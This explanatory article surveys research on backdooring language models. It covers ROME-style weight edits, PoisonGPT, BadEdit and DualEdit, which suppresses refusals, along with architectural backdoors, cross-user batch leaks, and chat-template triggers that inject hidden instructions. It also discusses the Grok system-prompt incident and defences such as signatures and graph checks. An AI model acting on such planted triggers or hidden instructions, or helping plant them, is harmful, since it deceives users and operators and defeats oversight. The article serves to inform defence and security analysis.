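Meng and colleagues tested the method on false statements, such as "the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine". They made one edit at a time, 7,500 in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion weights), and checked three things after each edit.

| Share of test cases in which the model preferred | GPT-2 XL, before | GPT-2 XL, after | GPT-J, before | GPT-J, after |
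|---|---|---|---|---|
| the false answer to the edited statement | 22.2% | 100.0% | 16.3% | 99.9% |
| the false answer when the wording changed | 24.7% | 96.4% | 18.6% | 99.1% |
| the true answer for similar subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.9% |

The edit almost always produced the false answer, carried over to other wordings, and lowered the share of true answers for similar subjects by 3 or 4 points. When the team instead fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on the same single statement, the model also gave the false answer, but the share of true answers for similar subjects fell to 10.3%. That comparison exaggerates the gap between editing and poisoning, because a poisoner's examples are normally mixed with clean data, which helps the model retain other facts.

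A poisoner can't impose a condition like W′k = v on the weights, because the developer's training procedure determines how each document changes them. An editor chooses the matrix and calculates the change and, like an attacker who controls training, can test the result and try again. The editor's control is still incomplete, because the equation fixes only what one layer returns for one key, and later layers turn that output into words.

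Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's text with text from a gentler form of fine-tuning. They were more likely to find ROME's text consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less likely to find it fluent. The edited models also made up details to fit the new fact. After the edit about Curie, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine.

The associations also run in only one direction. Meng and colleagues needed one edit to change the model's output about the Space Needle and another to change its output when asked for Seattle's landmark. If the kettle company edits the memory attached to its own name, a customer who asks about the company may get a glowing answer. But a customer who asks which kettle to buy never types the name, so the question may not trigger the edited key.

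Later researchers applied ROME to models other than GPT and to content other than facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used it on a language model with a different architecture. *CounterMoral* (2026) used it to edit moral judgements. The researchers used a software library that supplied a default layer, so they could skip the search for the right layer to edit.

### From a false fact to a backdoor

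Three projects turned this kind of editing into an attack. *PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) inserted a false fact into a public model. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) inserted backdoors, and *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) inserted them into chat models trained to refuse harmful requests.

| Project | Models | Examples used | Time | Attack success rate | Effect on other tasks |
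|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonGPT* | GPT-J | 1 statement | not reported | one demonstration | 0.1% difference on one benchmark |
| *BadEdit* | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | 15 | 2 minutes and just over 6 minutes | 96% to 100% | losses under 1 point |
| *DualEdit* | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (main tests) | 10 | about 1 minute | 59% to 88% | average score between 0.5 points higher and 3 points lower |

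**PoisonGPT.** Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name almost identical to that of EleutherAI, which built the original. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two revealed what they had done. At the time, Mithril was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from.

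Anyone who asked the edited model about the Moon landing could get the false answer, even without a special trigger. To show how hard the edit would be to notice, Huynh and Hardouin compared the original and edited models on the ToxiGen benchmark and found a 0.1% difference in accuracy. But ToxiGen is about toxic language, so it was unlikely to catch an error about the Moon.

In a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, Huynh described the model as "essentially the same as the original model, modulo the moon landing fact". That is probably slightly overstated, since Meng and colleagues had found that a single ROME edit to GPT-J lowered its accuracy on similar subjects by about 4 points.

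BadEdit writes a backdoor into a model's weights, which is harder than writing in a fact. A trigger can appear in any sentence, and its key varies with the surrounding words, so one key isn't enough. Li and colleagues calculated a separate key and value from each of 15 poisoned examples, and included clean versions of the same examples to preserve ordinary behaviour. On GPT-2 XL, the edit altered about 31 million weights, or 2% of the model.

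For comparison, fine-tuning all of GPT-2 XL on 67,349 examples, half of them poisoned, took more than two hours and planted a backdoor that worked about as well as the edit's. The fine-tuning also lowered the share of exactly correct answers on an unrelated question-answering test from 44.5% to 31.6%. After the edit, the share was 44.3%.

Some of the evidence that the edit is harmless is weaker than it looks. Without examples in the prompt, the clean and edited versions of GPT-2 XL both judged whether film reviews were positive with 57.8% accuracy. Guessing would give about 50%, so the edit could not have lowered accuracy much. With a few examples in the prompt, both versions scored about 86%, which is better evidence.

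One of the four tasks resembles the kettle company's aim. The trigger made the models respond negatively to any topic 96% to 97% of the time. In ordinary conversations, the models' replies stayed very close to the originals. However, the trigger in these tests was a rare string.

**DualEdit.** GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old models without safety training. When Jiang and colleagues tried existing editing attacks on newer chat models, the models often began by agreeing to a harmful request but then refused. Those attacks only raised the probability of agreement. *DualEdit* also lowers the probability of words that tend to begin a refusal.

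The edit raised the three main models' compliance with harmful requests containing the trigger from 4–31% to 59–88%, depending on the model and the set of requests. On the same tests, the *BadEdit* method reached 46–67% and plain ROME 41–71%. Safety training doesn't explain all of the drop from *BadEdit*'s original near-perfect rates, because answering a harmful question in full is harder than producing one chosen label.

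Jiang and colleagues state that their method had the highest success rate throughout, but a related method, MEMIT, did slightly better in one of the nine main comparisons. The success rates may also include some answers that only partly complied. In several tests, the success rate and the share of answers that went back to refusing add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have been counted in both.

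Side effects were larger in the newer models than in the older ones. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Llama-2 gained half a point, while Llama-3.1 lost 1.9 points and Qwen2.5 lost 3.0. Qwen2.5 lost 7 points on a set of difficult science questions. The edit also changed how the models handled harmful requests without the trigger. On one set of these requests, Llama-3.1 complied with 34% before the edit and 20% afterwards. An operator who knew the original model well might notice that it had become stricter.

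The method also worked less well with triggers that have an everyday meaning. When the trigger was an ordinary word, the model complied far more often even when the word was absent. The kettle company wants to use its own name as the trigger, and none of the three projects tested anything quite like that.

### How noticeable is an edit?

Banerjee and Aarne treat direct changes to weights as a lower priority than poisoned training data, because they expect developers to notice the changes. Their two examples are pruning, which sets weights to zero and leaves obvious zeros in the file, and noising, which adds random numbers to the weights and makes the model's loss jump. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record the loss of each, so a sudden rise would stand out.

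Hong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion and expect that no complete defence against handcrafted backdoors will ever exist. They compare a model to a compiled program from an outside contractor. Security software can find known kinds of malicious code in such a program, but no tool can find every possible backdoor.

An attacker who edits a model directly can set any of its millions or billions of weights to any value. By comparison, someone who tampers with an image to fool a model may be able to shift only a thousand or so pixels by a few percent each, and researchers have built defences that provably resist such attacks. Proving that a network behaves correctly on all inputs is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

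Hong and colleagues' experiments support a narrower version of the claim. Their backdoors stayed more than 98% effective after they added noise to the weights or limited the weights' size, changes that can disable a fragile backdoor. They also tested Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for a small pattern that can push every image towards one label. In some tests on handwritten digits, it flagged their models no more than 10% of the time, while the backdoors still worked on over 98% of triggered images. These results show that the defences of the time relied on assumptions about how poisoners work, but not that every future test will fail. Hong and colleagues accept that for any single backdoored network, some test would find the backdoor.

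The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of change in mind. Pruning and noising damage a model crudely. Unlike pruning, a ROME edit doesn't set weights to zero, and since it barely affects most other answers, it probably barely affects the average loss either. Banerjee and Aarne's two examples are therefore weak evidence about precisely targeted edits.

The two sides also assume different defenders. Banerjee and Aarne write about a developer who has earlier copies of its own model. This developer can find any change by subtracting the saved weights from the current ones, without having to recognise it as a backdoor. A ROME edit would appear as a difference in exactly one matrix. Banerjee and Aarne are therefore probably right that a careful developer would catch an edit to its own model, although the saved copies matter more than the visible damage. Hong and colleagues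 write about a customer who receives a model from someone else. This customer has no earlier copy to compare it with and can't rely on visible damage either.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved that no efficient test can tell certain backdoored image classifiers from clean ones, even with full access to the weights. The proof relies on a standard assumption that a particular statistical problem is hard to solve.

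### What checksums and signatures can settle

Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. A swap requires the same write access as a direct edit, but gives the attacker full control over how the model is trained. To stop swaps, they recommend checksums, signed checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and checks on a model's origin at every stage of development.

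A checksum is a short code that a program computes from every byte of a file. Changing even one weight changes the checksum. If the checksum method is well designed, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same checksum. But an attacker who can replace both the model and the published checksum can still fool the user.

A digital signature solves this problem. The developer signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't sign an altered file in the developer's name.

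A valid signature shows whose key signed a model file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not whether the model was sound when it was signed.

| What happened | What a signature check shows |
|---|---|
| An intruder edits or swaps the model after the developer signs it | The check fails, and the operator knows that the file has changed |
| A stranger uploads an edited copy under a similar name and signs it | The check succeeds, but names the stranger as the signer |
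| An employee edits the weights before the developer signs them | The check succeeds |
| The developer trained on poisoned data without knowing it | The check succeeds |
| The developer planted the backdoor | The check succeeds |

A server that verifies a model file only when it arrives won't detect that someone replaced it a month later. A signature helps customers only if they know whose signature to expect. In the PoisonGPT case, a careful user could have compared the file with EleutherAI's original, but a user who misread the uploader's name would have looked up the impostor's checksum, which would have matched.

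Legitimate changes also produce files that don't match the original signature. People who share models often fine-tune them or store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The person who made the new version can sign it, but the user then has to trust that person as well as the original developer.

If a developer signs each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) as training produces it, an employee can't edit an old checkpoint and pass it off as the original. The employee would have to make the change between two signed checkpoints, where it would look like part of the training. To rule that out, someone would have to show that honest training leads from one checkpoint to the next.

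Repeating the training doesn't easily show this. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes the exact weights practically impossible to reproduce, and that training a large model a second time would often cost too much. Their company had a commercial interest in the problem, but Hong and colleagues describe the same obstacle.

Hong and colleagues suggest that an outside trainer should instead supply a cryptographic proof that it followed the customer's instructions. When they wrote, nobody could do this efficiently for neural networks. Such a proof would expose an edit made after training, because the edited weights wouldn't follow from the agreed procedure. It wouldn't expose poison in the agreed data, because a trainer who used 250 malicious documents as instructed could still produce a valid proof.

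## Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can also change the operations that use a model's weights without changing the weights themselves. The kettle company could add a few operations to a chatbot's architecture that do nothing until a customer types the company's name. A checksum of the weights would still match, and a shop that retrained the model on its own data could unknowingly keep the backdoor.

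In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind for image classifiers. Later researchers treat it as the founding case. Adding operations to a finished model is a direct edit, but if the victim trains the altered architecture from scratch, the attacker has also changed one of the inputs to training.

### A path that adds zero

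Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a second path to an image classifier. It runs from the original picture to the point just before the final layers, where it joins the features, such as edges and shapes, that the earlier layers have picked out:

> scores = FinalLayers( Features(x) + d(x) )

Here x is the picture and d is a trigger detector. Without the trigger, d(x) is close to zero and the classifier works almost as before. The trigger makes d(x) so large that it outweighs the features.

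The trigger was a small black-and-white checkerboard in one corner of the picture. For each patch, the detector calculates one number that is large if the patch contains white pixels and another that is large if it contains black ones, then multiplies them. With invented numbers, a plain white patch gives 50 × 0 = 0 and a checkerboard gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. An earlier version looked only for a white square and worked less well because other white areas could set it off.

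The detector uses only fixed operations, such as averages and exponentials, so it has no weights for training to change. It has to read the original image because everything later in the network depends on weights that the attacker can't predict if somebody else will train the model.

### Three routes on one task

The team compared this backdoor with one made by poisoning training data, using the BadNets method, and one from the handcrafted weights of Hong and colleagues. The first two columns of figures below are for CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy.

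| Route | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on triggered images | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.4% | 77.8% | | |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% | faded gradually | gone |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% | gone after one epoch | gone |
| Added path in the architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | remained | remained |

For the fine-tuning test, the attacker trained a classifier on German traffic signs, and the victim fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. For the last test, the victim kept the architecture of a CIFAR-10 classifier, reset all its weights to random values and trained it to recognise 12 celebrities. The model with the added path then gave the label "Will Smith" to every triggered example that the team displayed. The team repeated the retraining 50 times for each attack, and also tried it on CIFAR-10 and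 the German signs, where again only the architectural backdoor survived.

The CIFAR-10 figures come from the best of 50 models for each attack, because the team assumed an attacker who controls training and can discard failures. The poisoned-data row therefore applies to an attacker who builds the model and poisons its training data, not to an outsider who can only poison the data.

The two attacks also differ in how much control they give the attacker, even though their scores of 10.1% and 10.0% are nearly equal. Poisoning normally makes the model give triggered pictures a label that the attacker chose. If every picture gets that label, accuracy is 10%, because the label is correct for a tenth of the pictures. The added path gives the same accuracy with a label that the attacker didn't choose.

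### Why the added path stayed

The poisoned and handcrafted backdoors consist of weights, which fine-tuning changes and retraining from scratch discards, so those two backdoors could hardly have survived retraining. The added path has no weights for either process to change or discard.

The rest of the model could still learn to cancel the path. If the detector often responds to ordinary training pictures, training can produce a second function that mimics the detector's output and subtracts it. This is less likely if the detector stays near zero on those pictures, because there is then little output to cancel.

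Bober-Irizar and colleagues also used an automated search to look for backdoored architectures. The backdoors it found were too weak to matter, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of them within a few epochs. This supports the idea that architectural backdoors persist because of a fixed detector and a direct route past the trained layers, and that an unusual architecture alone isn't enough.

Two things may explain why the handcrafted backdoor disappeared quickly in this comparison, although Hong and colleagues claim that handcrafted weights can resist fine-tuning. The comparison may have used a weaker version of the attack, since its handcrafted model still classified 19.6% of triggered pictures correctly, while Hong and colleagues reported a 100% attack success rate on CIFAR-10. The new task may also matter, because handcrafted backdoors use neurons that the original task hardly needs, and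 a model that has to learn different traffic signs may start using those neurons. Neither team tested the second explanation.

A backdoor stored in a model's weights can also survive fine-tuning if the attacker plans for it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a training method that makes later updates less likely to disturb the backdoor. In language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, more than 99% of the backdoor's effect persisted through several rounds of fine-tuning. However, only an architectural backdoor can survive a complete reset of the weights.

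### What the victim has to reuse

An architectural backdoor reaches a victim only if the victim runs the attacker's code or loads the attacker's model graph, a file that lists a model's operations and how they connect. Someone who loads only the attacker's weights into the official code does not get the backdoor.

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers usually load a ready-made model or copy its definition from GitHub, and rarely edit it, because small changes can affect performance a lot. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that many popular language models also require users to run the code that comes with them. Refusing to run such code doesn't fully protect users, because a graph made only of standard operations can contain the backdoor.

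The attacker's added operations are also visible to anyone who inspects the architecture. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from input to output, and using automatic tools to look for components whose output always stays within a fixed range. A customer can also compare a downloaded definition with the official one, though legitimate versions of the same network often differ slightly.

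People are poor at spotting the additions by eye. Langford and colleagues gave 11 students two minutes to point out anything suspicious in each model definition, and the students found the backdoor in 37% of cases. Language models did better, even in early 2024.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with 14 reviewers, mostly PhD students. The reviewers had 15 minutes to compare clean and altered files for two models, and none raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One reviewer found the backdoor in one model, and nobody found the one in the other model.

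Both studies are too small to give a reliable detection rate, and the reviewers had less time than a paid security review would take. However, they started with the right files, which would be harder to find in a complete project.

### Choosing the wrong answer

The first design could make a classifier wrong, but the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave, because that depended on the weights the victim's training produced. In a simplified example, the detector adds 2,500 to one feature, and the victim's final layer multiplies this feature by 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "frog". This adds 1,500 to the score for "cat" and 1,000 to the score for "frog", so every triggered picture is classified as a cat. After another training run, the two weights might be swapped, and every triggered picture would be classified as a frog.

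In their published version, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) connected the detector directly to the output for one chosen label. The model then gave that label to images containing the trigger 100% of the time, even after it was retrained from scratch. They used the original design for their main tests because the unusual output layer is much easier to spot.

Langford and colleagues removed most of the other limits. They built detectors from logic gates such as "and" and "not", using operations that have no weights, so an attacker can choose any pattern as the trigger. For a detector D that gives exactly 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, one of their designs is

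> altered output = f(x) × (1 − D(x))

where f is the original classifier. Without the trigger, the altered output is f(x). With the trigger it is zero, whatever the weights in f, so no amount of retraining can remove the effect. Training can't learn to compensate either, because an output fixed at zero sends no learning signal back to the weights.

The team described 12 types of architectural backdoor, half of which let the attacker choose the result, and tested them mainly on CIFAR-10 with an image classifier called ResNet18. All 12 had a 100% attack success rate. When the researchers trained clean and altered models from the same random starting point, the final weights were bit-for-bit identical. An operator who tests such a model on ordinary pictures will see no loss of accuracy.

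The operator might notice the extra computation. Eleven of the twelve designs made the model 3.5% to 8% slower, and the other made it more than 100 times slower. Ten of the twelve took 22 lines of code or fewer.

An attacker can also add one of these backdoors after training. The researchers loaded the weights of a normal ResNet18 into several altered versions of the network. Accuracy stayed at about 93% in most of them and fell by 2.2 percentage points in the worst one, which had an imprecise detector.

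### From labels to sentences

A classifier's outputs have fixed meanings. If the third output stands for "cat", it does so whatever the weights are, so an attacker can add a path to the architecture that forces that output. Making a chatbot praise a kettle this way is harder, because the praise takes many words that fit the customer's question.

The first attempt with language avoided this problem by only trying to confuse the model. Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, added a module that injects a lot of random noise when certain words appear. Although the title refers to large language models, they tested text classifiers. The largest was BERT, a 2018 model with about 109 million weights.

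The trigger cut BERT's accuracy at sorting financial news into 20 topics from 86% to 9%. On film reviews, accuracy fell only from 91% to 61%, because a random choice between two labels is right half the time. When Miah and Bi fine-tuned backdoored models on new tasks, the architectural backdoor hardly changed, while one planted by poisoning faded. However, a filter that deletes words that look out of place undid most of the damage on some tasks. On general news stories, it raised accuracy on triggered text from 34% to 82%.

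Briglia and colleagues gave the attacker much more control over models that answer questions about pictures. They used a technique called steering, which pushes a model's internal state in a direction associated with some behaviour. To find the direction, they averaged the internal state over examples with the behaviour and over examples without it, and took the difference:

> s = λ × (average with the behaviour − average without it)
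>
> altered state = original state + T(x) × s

Here λ sets the strength of the push, and T(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't.

One test comes close to the kettle company's aim. The researchers calculated a direction from 50 pictures of BMWs and 50 of other cars, and used an everyday word as the trigger. When a question contained this word, two models with 7 and 8 billion weights identified nearly all of 7,517 pictures of other makes as BMWs. Their accuracy without the word didn't change. A real operator would probably still notice, because customers would often use such a common word and get plainly wrong answers.

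Steering can make the results it biases less accurate. In an image search system, steering raised the share of top results that showed women from 15% to 65%, but the share of searches in which the correct picture came first fell from 35% to 12%.

Briglia and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can't disable their trigger detector because it has no trainable weights. That is true of the detector, but the direction s does depend on the model's weights, because the attacker calculates it from one particular model's internal states. Light fine-tuning may leave those states similar enough for the push to keep working. After retraining from scratch, the same direction would probably correspond to something else or to nothing. A steering backdoor therefore offers more control over the output than a path wired to a fixed label, but is likely to be less durable.

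As a defence, the team measured how much the internal state changes from each layer to the next and trained a detector to flag unusual changes. It caught all 500 triggered questions in one test, with false alarms on 2.6% of ordinary ones. In the image search test it caught 92.4%, with false alarms on about 10%. This kind of monitoring works only when somebody uses the trigger, so it can't show before release that a model has no backdoor.

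### Leaks between users in the same batch

Companies that run language models often process several customers' requests together to make better use of the hardware. Such a group is also called a batch, though it contains live requests rather than training examples. Each answer should depend only on its own request.

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, showed how an altered architecture can break this separation. The attacker changes the model before a company deploys it, then uses the service like any other customer and sends a request with the trigger. The researchers, mostly from Google DeepMind, described three attacks on another person whose request is in the same batch:

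- **Get** sends a copy of the victim's answer to the attacker.
- **Set** lets the attacker dictate the victim's answer.
- **Steer** pushes the victim's answer in a chosen direction. It can also reveal the victim's question, by making the model repeat it.

The researchers measured only steering. They treated the other two as certain to work once triggered, because those only copy data from one position in the batch to another. For steering, they briefly trained one or two layers on 100 examples of the answer they wanted, stored the resulting change in the weights, and applied it only when the trigger appeared. The attack therefore combines an architectural change with a little training.

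The table gives the best result for each goal across the layers they tried, with the unaltered model's rate in brackets.

| Goal | Gemma, 2 billion weights | Qwen2-VL, 2 billion weights | Apertus, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 93% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |
| Refuse to answer | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

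Results depended heavily on the layer: with Gemma, the threat appeared in 99% of answers for the best layer and 3% for the worst. An attacker can test every layer before publishing the model, so the best figures are the relevant ones. But the attacker can't choose who else is in the batch, which makes it hard to spy on a particular person. Küchler and colleagues think code review may deter a rogue employee at a leading AI company, and see more danger from third parties who convert models to other formats or republish fine-tuned versions.

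They also propose a check that examines the model graph before deployment. It numbers the users in a batch and works out, for every value in the graph, the lowest and highest numbers among the users whose data could have influenced it. A value that depends only on user 2 gets the pair (2, 2). If an operation combines it with a value from user 5, the result gets (2, 5). Because the two numbers differ, the check detects that data from different users has mixed. If every output has only its own user's number, the graph provably keeps users' data separate.

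The researchers ran the check on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe, though only for the input sizes tested, and found leaks in 269. Those leaks looked accidental. They came from an operation that saves memory by storing numbers with fewer digits and chooses the rounding scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. One user's data can therefore slightly affect how the model rounds another's, but this would be difficult to exploit. The check reached neither result for the other 1,050 files. It needs fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation in the graph, and many models don't meet those conditions.

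A model that passes this check can still have a backdoor. If the kettle company's path changes only the answer to the customer who typed its name, no data crosses between users, so the check doesn't detect the backdoor.

### How much of the evidence concerns language models

The evidence that architectural backdoors survive retraining comes almost entirely from small image classifiers. Work on large language models is newer and mostly measures what an attacker can make the model do.

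| Study | Models tested | Can the attacker choose the result? | Evidence that the backdoor lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bober-Irizar and colleagues | Small image classifiers | Only in a more visible variant | Tests of fine-tuning and retraining |
| Langford and colleagues | Mainly one image classifier | In half of the designs | Training from scratch, and a mathematical argument |
| Miah and Bi | Text classifiers, up to 109 million weights | No | Tests of fine-tuning |
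| Küchler and colleagues | Language models, 2 to 8 billion weights | Yes | None |
| Briglia and colleagues | Models for text and images, including two with 7 and 8 billion weights | Yes | An argument about fine-tuning |

The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the size of the model, so a fixed path that blanks out a large language model's answer should survive retraining too. No comparable result exists for a backdoor that makes a chatbot produce specific, fluent text.

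There is even less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, reports that a commercial scanner checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 warnings. These cover unsafe or suspicious findings of every kind, and only some concern architecture. One warning labelled the public model SoccerTwos as containing an architectural backdoor. The survey calls such cases suspicious rather than confirmed, because nobody has publicly shown that any of the flagged additions responds to a trigger.

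## Changing templates, prompts and numerical settings

A chatbot also depends on parts outside its weights and architecture, including the chat template, the system prompt, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and numerical settings such as the sampling temperature. Someone who changes any of these can change the chatbot's behaviour without altering its weights.

### A condition in the chat template

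The chat template is a small program that runs on every request. It labels each message as coming from the operator, the customer or the chatbot, and joins the messages in the format the developer used in training.

Developers write most templates in Jinja2, a language that fills in text and supports loops and conditions. Ordinary templates need conditions, for example to add instructions about tools only when the chatbot has tools.

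A condition can also check what the customer typed. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, used this to build a backdoor. If T is the original template, the altered one works as follows:

> trigger absent: text for the model = T(conversation)
>
> trigger present: text for the model = hidden instruction + T(conversation)

The template places the hidden instruction before the operator's system prompt, where chat models learn to treat text as authoritative. The customer sees neither the template nor the instruction. The addition took fewer than ten lines, and templates can run to hundreds of lines.

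This suits the kettle company well, because the altered template can look for the company's name and tell the model to recommend the company whenever the name appears. The program compares letters exactly, so the behaviour can't spread to unrelated conversations, whereas a backdoor learned from examples can. The model writes the praise itself, so the praise fits the question. The template could also look for the word "kettle", which would reach customers who have never heard of the company.

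The backdoor is also easy to remove, since replacing the template deletes it. A customer might expose it by persuading the chatbot to repeat its instructions.

### Eighteen models, with and without the trigger

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger. The trigger was an ordinary phrase that people might add to a question. The hidden instruction was to give wrong but believable answers.

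Average accuracy fell from about 90% to 15% when the altered template and the trigger were both present. Individual results varied widely, as this selection shows.

| Model | Correct answers, original template, no trigger | Correct answers, altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
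| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The wrong answers sounded plausible. Asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor instead of a priest.

Within the Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, the larger models gave fewer correct answers when the backdoor was triggered. Fogel and colleagues suggest that the attack works better on models that follow instructions more faithfully, but they haven't established the cause. If they are right, this backdoor will become more effective as models improve.

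The researchers report no measurable loss when the trigger or the altered template was missing, but accuracy moved by up to 1.7 percentage points on average, and by 6 points in the most affected model. These differences probably come from adding the trigger phrase to the question, which changes the text even with a clean template, rather than from the backdoor. Without the trigger, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so the model should give the same answers.

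In a second test, the hidden instruction told the models to include a web address the attacker had chosen. The models included it in about 90% of triggered answers when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's headline figure of more than 80% therefore holds for two of the three versions.

The team also tested the backdoor on agents. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, three models carried out the attacker's task in 61%, 69% and 19% of triggered runs. Defences for agents mostly check for malicious instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads, so they had little effect on an instruction that came from the template. On a second benchmark, one defence did cut the attack's success rate against a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary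 tasks.

Two of the four authors work for Pillar Security, which sells security for AI systems and benefits if customers worry about attacks like this one. The other two work for Fujitsu. However, the team released its code and results for others to check, and a university group in China has reported a closely related attack.

### When the model has to check for the trigger

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also altered chat templates, but its templates added the same sentence to the system prompt whether or not the input contained the trigger. The sentence told the model to give a certain label to any text containing the trigger, so the model itself had to detect the trigger and follow the instruction.

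This was much less reliable. Llama-3.1-70B gave the attacker's label to 99.6% of film reviews that contained the trigger word. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, did so for only 47%, even though half of the reviews belonged under that label. On product reviews with six categories, a Mistral model gave the attacker's label 16.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

The model also received the extra sentence with every request, so it could affect ordinary answers. The Mistral model's accuracy at recognising spam fell from 77% to 52%, although most of the other models lost little or no accuracy.

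Wang and colleagues also tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They couldn't alter these online services' templates, so they put the same sentence in the system prompt. The success rate was between 91% and 100% on every task. This supports the idea that models that follow instructions better are easier to attack this way, but it doesn't show that an outsider could change the templates on those companies' servers.

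### How much access a template backdoor needs

In the attack by Fogel and colleagues, the attacker needs full control of a model file, and the victim has to choose that file. The attacker doesn't need to see the training data, train the model, enter the victim's servers or be present when somebody uses the trigger. Fogel and colleagues argue that "no traditional access requirement remains", but this is true only of access to the victim.

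It is quite plausible that a shop would download a model converted by a stranger, since most users of small open models do. Developers usually publish their models at full precision, and volunteers convert them into smaller versions that run on ordinary computers. Most of these smaller versions use a format called GGUF, which packs the weights, the tokenizer and the template into one file. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories.

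But the attacker's file is then one of 1.8 million. Fogel and colleagues measured what happens after a victim installs the file, but not how many people would install it. The kettle company would need to attract downloads, perhaps by imitating a trusted name, as the makers of PoisonGPT did. It couldn't reach a shop that uses the developer's own online service unless someone inside the developer's company helped.

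Like the template attacker, an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages has no access to training. Fogel and colleagues also oversimplify when they compare template attacks with data poisoning, because they list poisoning as an attack that needs such access, which fits a builder or a data supplier but not this outsider. The outsider has little control over the result but may affect everyone who uses the developer's model, while the template attacker has exact control but affects only the people who install one particular copy.

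The victim's software also has to use the template that came with the file. Operators can supply their own instead, and one who always loads a trusted template would be safe from this backdoor. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, a web-browsing agent leaked test card details at a mock shop. According to their notes on reproducing the test, they loaded the altered template from a separate file when they started the server. The agent should behave the same way if the template comes inside the model file.

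The platforms offered little protection at the time. The team uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and shows that one passed its automatic scans without a warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe file contents, while a chat template is plain text made of normal commands. When the team reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided the problem wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

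### The change to Grok's system prompt

Employees and intruders can change a live system without waiting for a download. The best-known case happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change was unauthorised, violated company policy and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI didn't name the person, publish the altered wording or explain how the change got past its reviewers. VentureBeat also quoted a Grok reply that blamed a "rogue employee", but what chatbots output about their own configuration is poor evidence.

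Newsday (2025) reported that Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to posts about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and received a reply about attacks on white farmers. The South African government strongly denies that any genocide is taking place.

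Golbeck concluded from the near-identical answers that somebody had fixed the response in advance and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. Nobody outside xAI can check this because the wording is unknown, but it would fit how system prompts work. A template's condition either matches the customer's words or doesn't, while the model has to interpret an instruction in a prompt and may apply it where the writer didn't expect.

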